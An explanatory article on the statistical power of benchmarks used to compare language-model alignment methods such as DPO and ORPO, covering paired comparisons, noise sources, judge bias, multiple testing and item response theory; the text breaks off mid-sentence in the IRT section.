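# Designing alignment evaluations with enough power to tell training methods apart

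## What it takes to tell two training methods apart

After pretraining, a language model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions or answer in the way people like. Alignment training is meant to fix this, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods for it. They usually argue for a new method by comparing scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for grading the answers. The gains they report are often a few percentage points. Distinguishing such gains from luck requires enough statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists.

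In a typical comparison, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with eight methods (*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*). On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of a few hundred difficult prompts, the model trained with ORPO scored 20.9% and the one trained with DPO, the usual baseline, scored 19.0%. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about two points either way.

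Researchers in the field give considerable weight to gaps of this size. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, Sun (2026) argued for a new variant of DPO based on its score of 46.4% on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, compared with 44.0% for the best rival and 41.8% for DPO. Sun reported no error bars for these scores.

ORPO's 1.9-point lead might mean that it is better than DPO. But the lead could also come from the particular prompts, the answers the two models happened to generate, inconsistent grading, one training run having gone a little better than the other, or a grading bias toward ORPO's style.

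### The methods and the benchmarks

Most alignment pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers by raising the probability it gives to each of them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the two stages that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds. Developers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers receive a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model it started as.

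Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. It works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and for each pair it minimizes

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta(d_w-d_l)}\right)$$

Here $d_w$ is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, $d_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer, and $\beta$ is a constant that the researcher tunes. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. Most of the variants change part of this formula. IPO replaces the logarithm with a squared distance from a target margin. SimPO removes the frozen copy and divides each log-probability by the answer's length. KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label on single answers. ORPO in its original form merges fine-tuning and preference learning into one stage.

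On preference benchmarks, a judge, usually a strong language model, scores each answer or picks the better of two. The three most common are AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) describes the first two as measuring how often the judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed reference model (a version of GPT-4 in both cases), and MT-Bench as using a score out of ten. AlpacaEval 2 also has a "length-controlled" win rate, which corrects for automatic judges' bias toward long answers. Instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval don't use a judge. Their prompts include requirements that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count or a specific format, so the same answer always gets the same grade, but a program can check only a narrow part of what people want from an answer.

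All these benchmarks score a checkpoint, which is one trained model. The paper's claim is about a training method, which would produce a slightly different checkpoint with a different random seed. This difference can affect results. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found standard deviations between seeds from 0.22 to more than 1.7 points of accuracy, depending on the method. Yet many papers report only one training run per method. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) is one of them, though it is unusual in listing this among its limitations.

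### Standard error, power and the factor of 2.8

In a simpler test than Arena-Hard, a judge might compare method B's answers with DPO's on 400 prompts and prefer B's on 52% of them. The preference margin, δ, is the distance of this head-to-head win rate from 50%, here two points. If the two models were equally good, each prompt would be a coin flip, and the standard error of the win rate (the typical size of its chance error) would be $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/400}$, or 2.5 points.

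By convention, researchers claim a difference only when a result at least as extreme as theirs would occur less than 5% of the time if no difference existed. This 5% is the significance level. To meet it, a win rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%, which here means 4.9 points, so a win rate of 52% falls well short.

That rule limits false alarms, but a test also needs power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference. If B's true win rate were 54.9%, exactly on the threshold, the measured rate would land above the threshold half the time, so the test would have 50% power. To reach 80% power, the true rate must be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed estimate lands no more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 80% of the time. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a design catches with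 80% power at the 5% level, is therefore 1.96 plus 0.84, or about 2.8, standard errors. For the 400 prompts, that is seven points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the general formula for comparing two language models.

Reducing the detectable margin to two points requires a standard error of 0.71 points. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts, so this takes 4,900 prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a ratio that a benchmark's maintainers could publish, the benchmark's number of prompts divided by the number needed. In the example, the ratio is 0.08.

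Even the significant results from a test this weak are misleading. If B's true margin is two points, the 400-prompt test comes out significant about one time in eight. A win for B is significant only if the measured margin is at least 4.9 points, so every significant win overstates the true margin by a factor of about 2.5 or more. If researchers publish only their significant results, the literature will fill up with exaggerated gains even if no one cheats.

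Back to ORPO and DPO. The published intervals imply standard errors of roughly 0.9 and 1.0 points, and so about 1.4 points for the difference if one treats the two scores as independent. The 1.9-point gap is then 1.4 standard errors, well short of significance. The smallest gap the design could reliably detect is about 3.9 points, and it would catch a true gap of 1.9 points only about 28% of the time. (Both models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would probably do better than this. It needs the individual verdicts, though, and a table of averages does not contain them.)

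None of this shows that ORPO and DPO are equal, because a non-significant result from a weak test is hardly evidence of anything. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which studies an unrelated subject, stored memories for language models, provides an example. It measured an effect of 0.009, but the smallest effect its experiment could have detected was about 0.033. The null result fits "no effect" and "an effect too small to see" about equally well.

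Some alignment papers handle this carefully. *AdaDPO* (2026) reports that its method scores 41.5% on Arena-Hard against DPO's 42.9%, and calls the difference not significant because the confidence intervals overlap. Overlap is a rough criterion, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the scores is significant. The conclusion still holds here because the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. The new method also leads by 0.02 points on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, and the paper doesn't treat that lead as meaningful.

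### Four sources of chance error

A benchmark is a sample from all the prompts its makers might have written, and another sample might have favored a different model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and points out that it exists even for a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tested frozen checkpoints against DPO on 400 prompts and again on 800 different ones. The models always produced their most probable answer and the judge was a fixed scoring model, so essentially only the prompts changed. An 8-billion-parameter checkpoint trained with a DPO variant called γ-PO won 53.6% of the comparisons on the first set and 49.8% on the second. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the same variant went from 47.3% to 54.6%.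 At both sizes, which method came out ahead depended on the set of prompts. None of the other ten methods reversed like this, either because their win rates were further from 50% or by chance.

Models usually sample their answers at random, so a second attempt at the same prompt gives different text and perhaps a different grade. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces this noise. In Miller's example, which uses 198 questions and assumed variances, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

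A language model judge can grade the same answer differently the second time it scores it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in single scores to this kind of within-question noise.

*Which training run.* Each method might have produced a luckier or an unluckier checkpoint.

Miller's formula covers the prompts and the answers. Adding the verdicts and the training runs gives an equation for the whole comparison. With *m* training runs per method, *n* shared prompts, *k* answers per prompt from each checkpoint and *j* verdicts per answer, the variance of the measured difference is about

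$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{generation}}}{nkm}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{nkjm}$$

and the standard error is its square root. The first numerator, $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$, is the variance from prompt to prompt of the true difference between the methods. $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance of a checkpoint's overall score around its method's average, and the 2 is there because there are two methods. The last two numerators are the variance that one pair of answers, and one round of judging, add to the difference on a single prompt, with both models' contributions already summed.

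The equation is approximate, partly because a new training run may improve results on some prompts and worsen them on others without changing the average. Much like generation noise, this variation shrinks as *nm* grows, but drawing more answers from the same checkpoint doesn't reduce it.

What a researcher gets for the money depends on where the symbols sit:

| Purchase | Terms that shrink | Terms that stay |
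|---|---|---|
| More prompts (*n*) | prompt, generation, judge | run |
| More training runs (*m*) | run, generation, judge | prompt |
| More answers per prompt (*k*) | generation, judge | prompt, run |
| More verdicts per answer (*j*) | judge | prompt, run, generation |

Adding prompts shrinks three of the four terms, since *n* divides them, but it doesn't shrink the fourth. Suppose checkpoints from the same method vary with a standard deviation of one point, and each method gets a single run. Then even with a million prompts and a perfect judge, the standard error of the difference cannot fall below about 1.4 points, and the minimum detectable effect cannot fall below about four. Adding training runs has a limit too, because no number of runs removes the first term if the prompts stay fixed.

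The confidence intervals in most papers leave out the run term. They are usually calculated from how much the results vary across prompts. Each prompt has its own freshly sampled answer and its own verdict, so this variation includes the prompt, generation and judge terms. It doesn't include variation between training runs, because every prompt is tested on the same two checkpoints. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their intervals as conditional on the trained checkpoints. Such an interval supports a claim about the two checkpoints, but a claim about the two methods needs a wider one, and researchers can't estimate how much wider from a single run per method.

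### Errors that do not average out

Judge bias is deliberately left out of the equation. The judge term covers only inconsistency, which averages out over many verdicts. If a judge consistently prefers longer answers or a certain tone, that error doesn't average out, and more data only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

A judge's bias distorts a comparison when it favors one method's answers over the other's. If the judge overrates both methods by the same amount, the bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The judge in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* may favor one method, because the same model, GPT-4o, also rated the training data.

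*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO beat plain supervised fine-tuning on one benchmark and lost to it on another. On AlpacaEval 2, the paper's own DPO checkpoint scored 19.2%, against 6.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then tested publicly released checkpoints, trained from the same 8-billion-parameter base model, on Arena-Hard. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge because OpenAI had retired the one used in earlier papers. All eight preference-trained checkpoints scored below supervised fine-tuning, which got 26.4% to DPO's 16.3%. The intervals were about two points or less, so sampling more prompts of the same kind would not have put DPO ahead. The two benchmarks differ in their prompts as well as their judges, which may explain part of the reversal. But the ranking also differed substantially from earlier Arena-Hard results, where the obvious change was the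 judge. These scores don't show which judge is closer to human opinion.

One partial remedy is to use several judges. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats the choice of judge as a separate source of variance, which shrinks with more judges but not with more prompts. On a safety benchmark with three judges, this choice accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores. Some of that variance would cancel in a comparison of two methods, which depends on the difference between their scores. Averaging over judges would not remove a bias they all share.

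Tuning also adds error that the equation leaves out. Sun ranked candidate settings of the new method by their AlpacaEval 2 score and reported the best as the headline result. If five settings were equally good and their errors independent, the top score would on average be nearly 1.2 standard errors above the true score. Choosing the settings on separate prompts avoids this bias.

Researchers disagree about which of these problems to attack first. Some would use more prompts and compare the models prompt by prompt, which takes little work and reduces most of the terms in the equation. Others would choose prompts of a difficulty at which the two models give different results, so that each prompt provides more information. The usual tool for this is item response theory, borrowed from educational testing. A third group would fix the judge, arguing that precision is worthless while its verdicts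 are biased. A fourth would repeat the training, arguing that a single checkpoint per method cannot support a claim about the method. Still others argue that the methods barely differ once researchers tune them with equal care, so a more powerful test would mostly confirm that the gap is too small to matter.

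## The case for more prompts and paired comparison

Language-processing research had weak tests before DPO. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated how small an improvement the then popular benchmarks could detect. On MRPC, a set of 1,725 sentence pairs, a new system had to beat the best existing system by about 1.6 points to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Papers claimed an average improvement of 0.6 points on it.

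Adding more prompts would help alignment papers too, since it shrinks three of the four terms in the variance equation. But before adding any, researchers can often gain a good deal of power from the data they already have by comparing the models prompt by prompt.

### What pairing removes

Suppose two checkpoints score $A_i$ and $B_i$ on prompt $i$, and a researcher compares their averages over $n$ prompts. If each checkpoint had answered its own separate set of prompts, the variance of the difference would be the sum of the two variances divided by $n$. When both answer the same prompts, it is

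$$\frac{\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

The covariance is usually positive, because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels this shared difficulty, but generation noise remains, as Miller notes, because the two models' responses are sampled independently.

If two models' scores have equal variances and correlation $\rho$, a paired analysis needs only $1-\rho$ times as many prompts as an unpaired one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* checked this on 40 comparisons among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) scored 58 models on the same 80 items and found that pairing lowered the smallest detectable gap by 41%. Detecting the same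 gap without pairing would take nearly three times as many items.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the prompts on which both checkpoints succeed, or both fail, cancel out. McNemar's test, the standard one for such data, therefore uses only the prompts on which they disagree. If the checkpoints disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ prompts, the minimum detectable effect is roughly $2.8\sqrt{d/n}$. On 500 prompts, that is 6.9 points for checkpoints that disagree on 30% of them and 2.8 points for checkpoints that disagree on 5%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this to systems that answer questions about videos. In that paper, a gain of 3.0 points between variants that seldom disagreed was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points between variants that disagreed often.

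In a paired comparison, two models must disagree on at least six tasks for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, so five disagreements all favor the same model about 6% of the time, and six do so about 3% of the time. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) considers a benchmark of 60 tasks, where six is 10% of the total. A change that truly fixed 5% of the tasks and broke none would come out significant only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks.

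Several common power calculators return a sample size based on the variance of one model's score. Multiplying that figure by $1-\rho$ to account for pairing gives too few prompts, because the difference between two models includes noise from both scores. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* gives the correct requirement as 1,028 prompts, while the shortcut gives 515.

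### Prompts that come in groups

All of this assumes that the prompts are independent. Many benchmarks instead ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into many languages, and a model that misreads the passage may then miss all of its questions. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which for a paired comparison is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\sum_i\sum_j d_{i,c}\,d_{j,c}}$$

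where $d_{i,c}$ is the score difference on prompt $i$ of group $c$, minus the average difference. If the prompts within a group are unrelated, the products of different prompts average out to zero and the ordinary formula returns. If they move together, the products add up, and in the extreme each group counts as one prompt. For single-model scores, Miller found that clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and raised it by only 10% on another, RACE-H.

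In a comparison, the clustering that matters is in the *difference* between the models' scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* describes two models 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. Detecting that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but it takes 13,621 after grouping them by subject, because one model's lead comes from a few subjects. The larger number applies to a claim about subjects in general, and the smaller one to a claim about those 14.

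Suppose a researcher has a language model write ten variants of each of 490 prompts, to reach the 4,900 needed for a two-point margin. With groups of size $g$ and a correlation $r$ between the differences within a group, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(g-1)r$. If $r$ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the 4,900 prompts give about as much precision as 1,320 independent ones.

### Averaging repeated answers

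A researcher who can't find more prompts can at least sample more answers to each. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one then cuts the variance of the model's score by a third, four answers cut it by half, and six cut it by five ninths. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

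Averaging several answers per question helps more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the variance that averaging can't reduce. It also affects how many questions a benchmark needs. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. (The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the paired difference. Miller derives this from a correlation of 0.5, which would actually give 1/12 and about 730 questions.) But the example assumes no generation noise. With one sampled answer per question and the generation noise from Miller's other examples, the requirement quadruples to nearly 3,900.

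The correct procedure is to average the answers to each prompt, then compute the standard error across prompts. Treating ten answers to one prompt as ten prompts makes the test look far stronger than it is. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each. Because repeats of a task tended to agree, the variance was 2.4 to 12.4 times what independent results would have given, and at the top of that range 13 runs of a task gave hardly more information than one.

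Miller advises against removing generation noise the way Khorasani and colleagues did, by making the model always give its most probable answer. In a true-or-false version of the example, the model would then always be right on a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it used to get right 40% of the time. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as with one sampled answer per question, but averaging several answers to each question can no longer reduce it.

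### How much noise there is in practice

Wang measured the variances that Miller assumed, comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. Wang separates data noise from prediction noise, which here is mostly generation noise.

On a benchmark where the models' accuracy is $p$, the variance of the paired difference on one question turned out to be close to $p(1-p)$. That is the variance of a single model's score, and half the variance of an unpaired comparison. The standard error of one model's score can therefore serve as a rough standard error for the paired difference between two models of similar accuracy.

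To see where the rule comes from, suppose that both models have the same chance $u_i$ of answering question $i$ correctly, and that these chances follow a Beta($p$, $1-p$) distribution, in which many questions are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The variance of $u_i$ is then $p(1-p)/2$, and this is also the covariance between the two scores. The paired variance is

$$2p(1-p)-2\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{2}=p(1-p)$$

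The correlation between the scores is 0.5, which would halve the number of questions needed. That is close to the factor of 2.15 above.

In this idealized case, all the noise left after pairing is prediction noise, and enough repeated answers would remove it. Real models differ on individual questions, so some data noise remains. Wang found that it was usually the smaller part, however, which is why pairing and averaging work so well together. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these typical figures at 50% accuracy:

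| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column gives only the threshold for significance. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 15 points in the first row and 3 to 6 in the last.

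A second example is closer to an alignment experiment. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish the runs. In a paired analysis, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors without adding any tasks. Alignment researchers also usually apply the methods they compare to a common base model, so they may see similar gains.

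If the rule of thumb held on Arena-Hard, the standard error of ORPO's 1.9-point lead over DPO would be about one point instead of 1.4. The lead would then be borderline significant, and the minimum detectable effect would fall from 3.9 points to about 2.7. This improvement would cost nothing, but it still wouldn't settle whether ORPO is better than DPO. These figures are also a guess, because Wang's data come only from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and the analysis doesn't correct for clusters.

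Averages can also mislead about which model is better. Wang imagines model A, which solves every question 10% of the time, and model B, which always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, 50% to A's 10%. But someone who can check the answers and try again will eventually solve everything with A and only half with B. Wang notes that post-training can narrow the range of questions a model can solve in this way, so it's worth checking for when comparing alignment methods.

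### How many preference judgments a margin needs

When a judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, the comparison is paired from the start. If method B wins with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$, each verdict has a variance of almost exactly 1/4 for small margins, and the standard error of the win rate over $n$ verdicts is $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The test has the desired power when the margin equals $z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}$ standard errors, where the two terms are the 1.96 and 0.84 from before. Solving for $n$ gives

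$$n\approx\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

At the 5% level, this is $1.96/\delta^2$ for 80% power and $2.63/\delta^2$ for 90%. (That 1.96 turns up again is a coincidence. Here it is 2.8 squared, divided by four.)

| True win rate | Margin (points) | Verdicts for 80% power | Verdicts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 2 | 4,900 | 6,570 |
| 55% | 5 | 785 | 1,050 |
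| 60% | 10 | 196 | 263 |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and the second version of Arena-Hard has 750. A head-to-head comparison on either set could detect a margin of about five points.

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) measured the margins between models in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers to their own prompts. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin was 32 points, which 26 votes would be enough to detect. Six of the 34 pairs were within 10 points of even. Their median margin was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 votes to detect at 90% power. On MT-Bench, three of 15 pairs were within 10 points of even, and their median margin of 3.7 points takes nearly 1,900 votes.

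These figures are imprecise because they come from so few pairs. Lee puts the tenth percentile of the Arena margins at 8.2 points, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 18.6, and the paper's appendix gives 13.3 for what appears to be the same quantity. The pairs also make vote counting look better than it is, because models with an obvious gap attract more votes, and most pairs differ by far more than two models trained from the same base in different ways. In the tests by Khorasani and colleagues, the win rate of γ-PO against DPO stayed within five points of 50%. The differences that alignment papers measure fall in the top three rows of the table.

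Lee advises running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and putting the observed margin into the formula. In the paper's example, a 56% win rate in 50 judgments leads to a plan for 731 judgments. But the standard error of that pilot is seven points, so the true margin could be anywhere from −8 to 20 points, and the plan could be far too small or ten times too big. It is safer to plan for the smallest margin worth knowing about. If that requires more judgments than can be collected, changing how they are divided among types of prompts may not help much. Lee proves that when the signal is spread evenly across types, no allocation does substantially better than a proportional one.

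Ties increase the number of prompts needed. Lee discards them, so the formula counts only decisive verdicts. The median tie rate was 11.4% across the well-sampled Arena pairs and 21.1% among the close ones. At the higher rate, getting the 785 decisive verdicts needed for a five-point margin takes about 995 prompts. Counting a tie as half a win for each side requires the same number of prompts as discarding ties, because if a share $t$ of verdicts are ties, it multiplies both the margin and the variance by $1-t$. The choice does affect what the result means. If half of all verdicts are ties, a method that wins 55% of the decisive ones has improved very few answers.

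### A common baseline or a direct match

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare methods only through each method's win rate against a fixed baseline model. The judge could instead compare the two methods' answers directly.

The baseline design wastes prompts. If the baseline beats both methods on a prompt, or loses to both, that prompt says nothing about which method is better. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured the waste with 22 models on Arena-Hard's second version, trying each model as the baseline. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. With o3 as the baseline, a pair of models received different verdicts on only 45% of prompts on average. With the best choice, o3 Mini, the figure was 61%. Detecting a 55% win rate *among the informative prompts* takes 785 of them in a two-sided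 test, and therefore about 1,290 prompts in the best case and 1,740 in the worst. (The paper's own figures are lower, 1,012 and 1,372, because it uses one-sided tests.)

Those numbers don't give the cost of choosing one design over the other, because a 55% win rate among informative prompts isn't the same thing as a 55% win rate head to head. A simple model does allow the comparison. Suppose that each answer's quality varies at random from prompt to prompt, that the judge picks the better answer, and that win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which each model has a strength and wins in proportion to it. For two nearly equal methods, the baseline design then needs more prompts than a direct match by these factors:

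| Methods' win rate against the baseline | Prompts needed, relative to head to head | Verdicts needed, relative to head to head |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 20% | 2.6 times | 5.2 times |
| 10% | 5.1 times | 10.1 times |

The last column is double the middle one because the baseline design takes two verdicts per prompt. ORPO and DPO, with scores near 20%, fall in the second row. Two checkpoints trained from the same starting point may also write similar answers. A direct comparison then gains even more, because whatever the answers share no longer obscures the difference.

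Comparing each method with a baseline can still work better than comparing the two directly in one situation. If one method's answers are always slightly better, but by less than the judge can notice, every direct comparison is a tie. If the baseline's answers are sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than both methods' answers, the small improvement occasionally changes the judge's verdict against the baseline, and over many prompts the win rates differ.

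Baselines are mainly useful for ranking many models. Comparing eight methods against a baseline takes eight verdicts per prompt, while comparing every pair takes 28, and later papers can add a ninth method without rerunning the rest. For this purpose, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a baseline of middling ability. When a paper proposes a new training method as an improvement on an existing one, they recommend comparing the two directly. This also avoids assuming that the method that does better against the baseline would win a direct comparison, which isn't always true when language models are the judges.

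### Testing many methods at once

Eight equally good methods make 28 pairs, and at the 5% level, an average of 1.4 of those comparisons will be significant by luck. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 28 comparisons, the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.12, and the number of prompts needed for 80% power doubles, from 785 to about 1,570 for a five-point margin. If the researcher decides in advance to make only the seven comparisons between DPO and the other methods, the threshold is 2.69 and about 1,250 prompts are enough.

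The penalty grows slowly after that. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) calculates it for a leaderboard of 37 models, or 666 pairs. With 100 items, the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations, and offsetting this would take about three times as many items. Holm's procedure is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's but gives the same protection against false positives. It tests the smallest p-value at the full correction, the next at a slightly weaker one, and so on until a test fails. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers it in a free Python library with paired tests and power calculations, which reduces the work of applying these methods.

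Adding prompts in batches and stopping once the result becomes significant makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance for a difference to appear by luck. Some methods remain valid however often the results are checked, but *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* reports that they required 2.15 times as many questions on MMLU-Pro. Fixing the number of prompts beforehand avoids the problem without requiring extra questions.

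Using several benchmarks can also help a researcher detect a difference between methods. Wang suggests dividing the difference on each benchmark by its standard error and combining the results. With equal weights, the researcher adds the results and divides by the square root of the number of benchmarks. If one method leads by 1.2 standard errors on each of three separate benchmarks, no single lead is significant, but the combined score of 2.1 is. This works only if the researcher includes every benchmark that was run, not just the favorable ones.

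### Biased judges and single training runs

The main objection to using more prompts and paired comparison is that they make a wrong answer more precise. Suppose two methods are equally good, but the judge's bias toward long answers gives one of them a 52% win rate. With 400 prompts, a researcher will report a false difference about one time in eight. With 4,900, this will happen 80% of the time, because a test that can detect a true two-point margin can also detect a two-point bias. Pairing doesn't remove the bias, since it consistently favors one method.

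Training runs raise a similar problem. Two equally good methods, each trained once, can score differently because results vary between runs. If the standard deviation between runs is one point and the reported standard error is 1.4 points, as for ORPO and DPO, the comparison will come out significant about 17% of the time instead of the intended 5%. If better analysis and more prompts reduce the standard error to half a point, the false positive rate rises to 51%. In Wang's comparisons of models that differed only in their training seed, one benchmark produced more significant differences than chance would, and another produced fewer.

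Supporters of larger tests can't answer this with still more prompts, but they have better arguments. They can argue that someone choosing which of two existing checkpoints to deploy needs to know only which checkpoint is better, not which method. They can also argue that the rival remedies depend on larger tests, since a researcher with 400 prompts and a standard error of 2.5 points would hardly notice a one-point difference between runs or a two-point bias in the judge.

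Whether the training runs or the prompts and verdicts add more noise depends on the number of prompts. In a head-to-head comparison with one run per method and a standard deviation between runs of one point of win rate, the runs contribute a standard error of 1.4 points. The prompts and verdicts contribute the same amount at 1,250 prompts. They are the larger source of noise in smaller tests, including today's preference benchmarks, which have 750 or 805 prompts. At the 4,900 prompts needed for a two-point margin, the training runs account for about four fifths of the variance.

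## The case for better-chosen prompts: item response theory

The sample sizes for pairwise verdicts assume a fixed margin between two methods, but the margin also depends on the prompts. Suppose two methods answer three quarters of a benchmark's prompts equally well, so the judge picks each method half the time, and method B wins 60% of the time on the remaining quarter. B's overall win rate is then 52.5%, which takes about 3,140 verdicts to detect. With prompts from that quarter alone, 196 verdicts would be enough.

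Collecting more prompts is a slow way to gain power, because halving the standard error takes four times as many. Using prompts on which the margin between methods is twice as large has the same effect on power without lengthening the test. But evaluators need to identify those prompts before running the comparison. Item response theory estimates which ones they are from the answers that other models have already given.

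Language researchers took up the idea about a decade ago. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) credits John Lalor and colleagues with early work in 2016 on using the theory to measure dataset quality, and Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues with using it in 2021 to filter out unsolvable questions.

### The logistic models

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each language model one number, its ability θ, and each prompt one number, its difficulty *b*. The probability that the model passes the prompt is

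$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty passes half the time. It passes 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher.

The Rasch model assumes that every prompt separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by multiplying θ − *b* by a discrimination parameter *a*. With *a* = 2, one extra unit of ability raises the pass rate from 50% to 88%, instead of to 73% as in the Rasch model. With *a* close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, as they might on a badly worded question. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) traces the two-parameter model to Frederic Lord's work in 1952 and Allan Birnbaum's in 1968.

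On a multiple-choice question even a hopeless model is sometimes right. The three-parameter model, which Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use, therefore adds a floor *c*:

$$P=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Some researchers also add a ceiling *d* below 100%, for questions that even the best models can't reliably get right.

Fitting any of these requires a table of which models passed which prompts. The software searches for the abilities and prompt parameters that make the observed table most probable. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers commonly set the average ability of the models in the table to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. To place a new model on the scale, they hold the prompt parameters fixed and estimate only its θ.

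In the two-parameter model, if everyone answers the same prompts, the estimate of θ depends on a model's answers only through the sum of *a* over the prompts it passed. Sharp prompts count for more than blunt ones, and difficulty as such earns no extra credit. This is easy to misread. Li and colleagues show two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, but have estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, and they point out that the abler one did better on hard questions. Those questions were also the more discriminating ones, which is where most of the credit comes from. (The floor complicates this a little, because the three-parameter model discounts right answers that were probably guesses.)

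Difficulty matters when models answer different prompts. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, warn that a model's average score on a subset of a benchmark depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the questions in that subset. An ability estimate corrects for this, provided the difficulty estimates are accurate.

### How much one prompt contributes

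A prompt is useful for comparing two models if a small change in ability changes the pass rate a lot relative to the noise in a single answer. In the two-parameter model the pass rate changes with ability at a rate of $aP(1-P)$, and a single answer has variance $P(1-P)$. Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the prompt's information:

$$I(\theta)=a^2P(1-P)$$

This is largest at $a^2/4$, where the model passes half the time. The test information is the sum over all prompts, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

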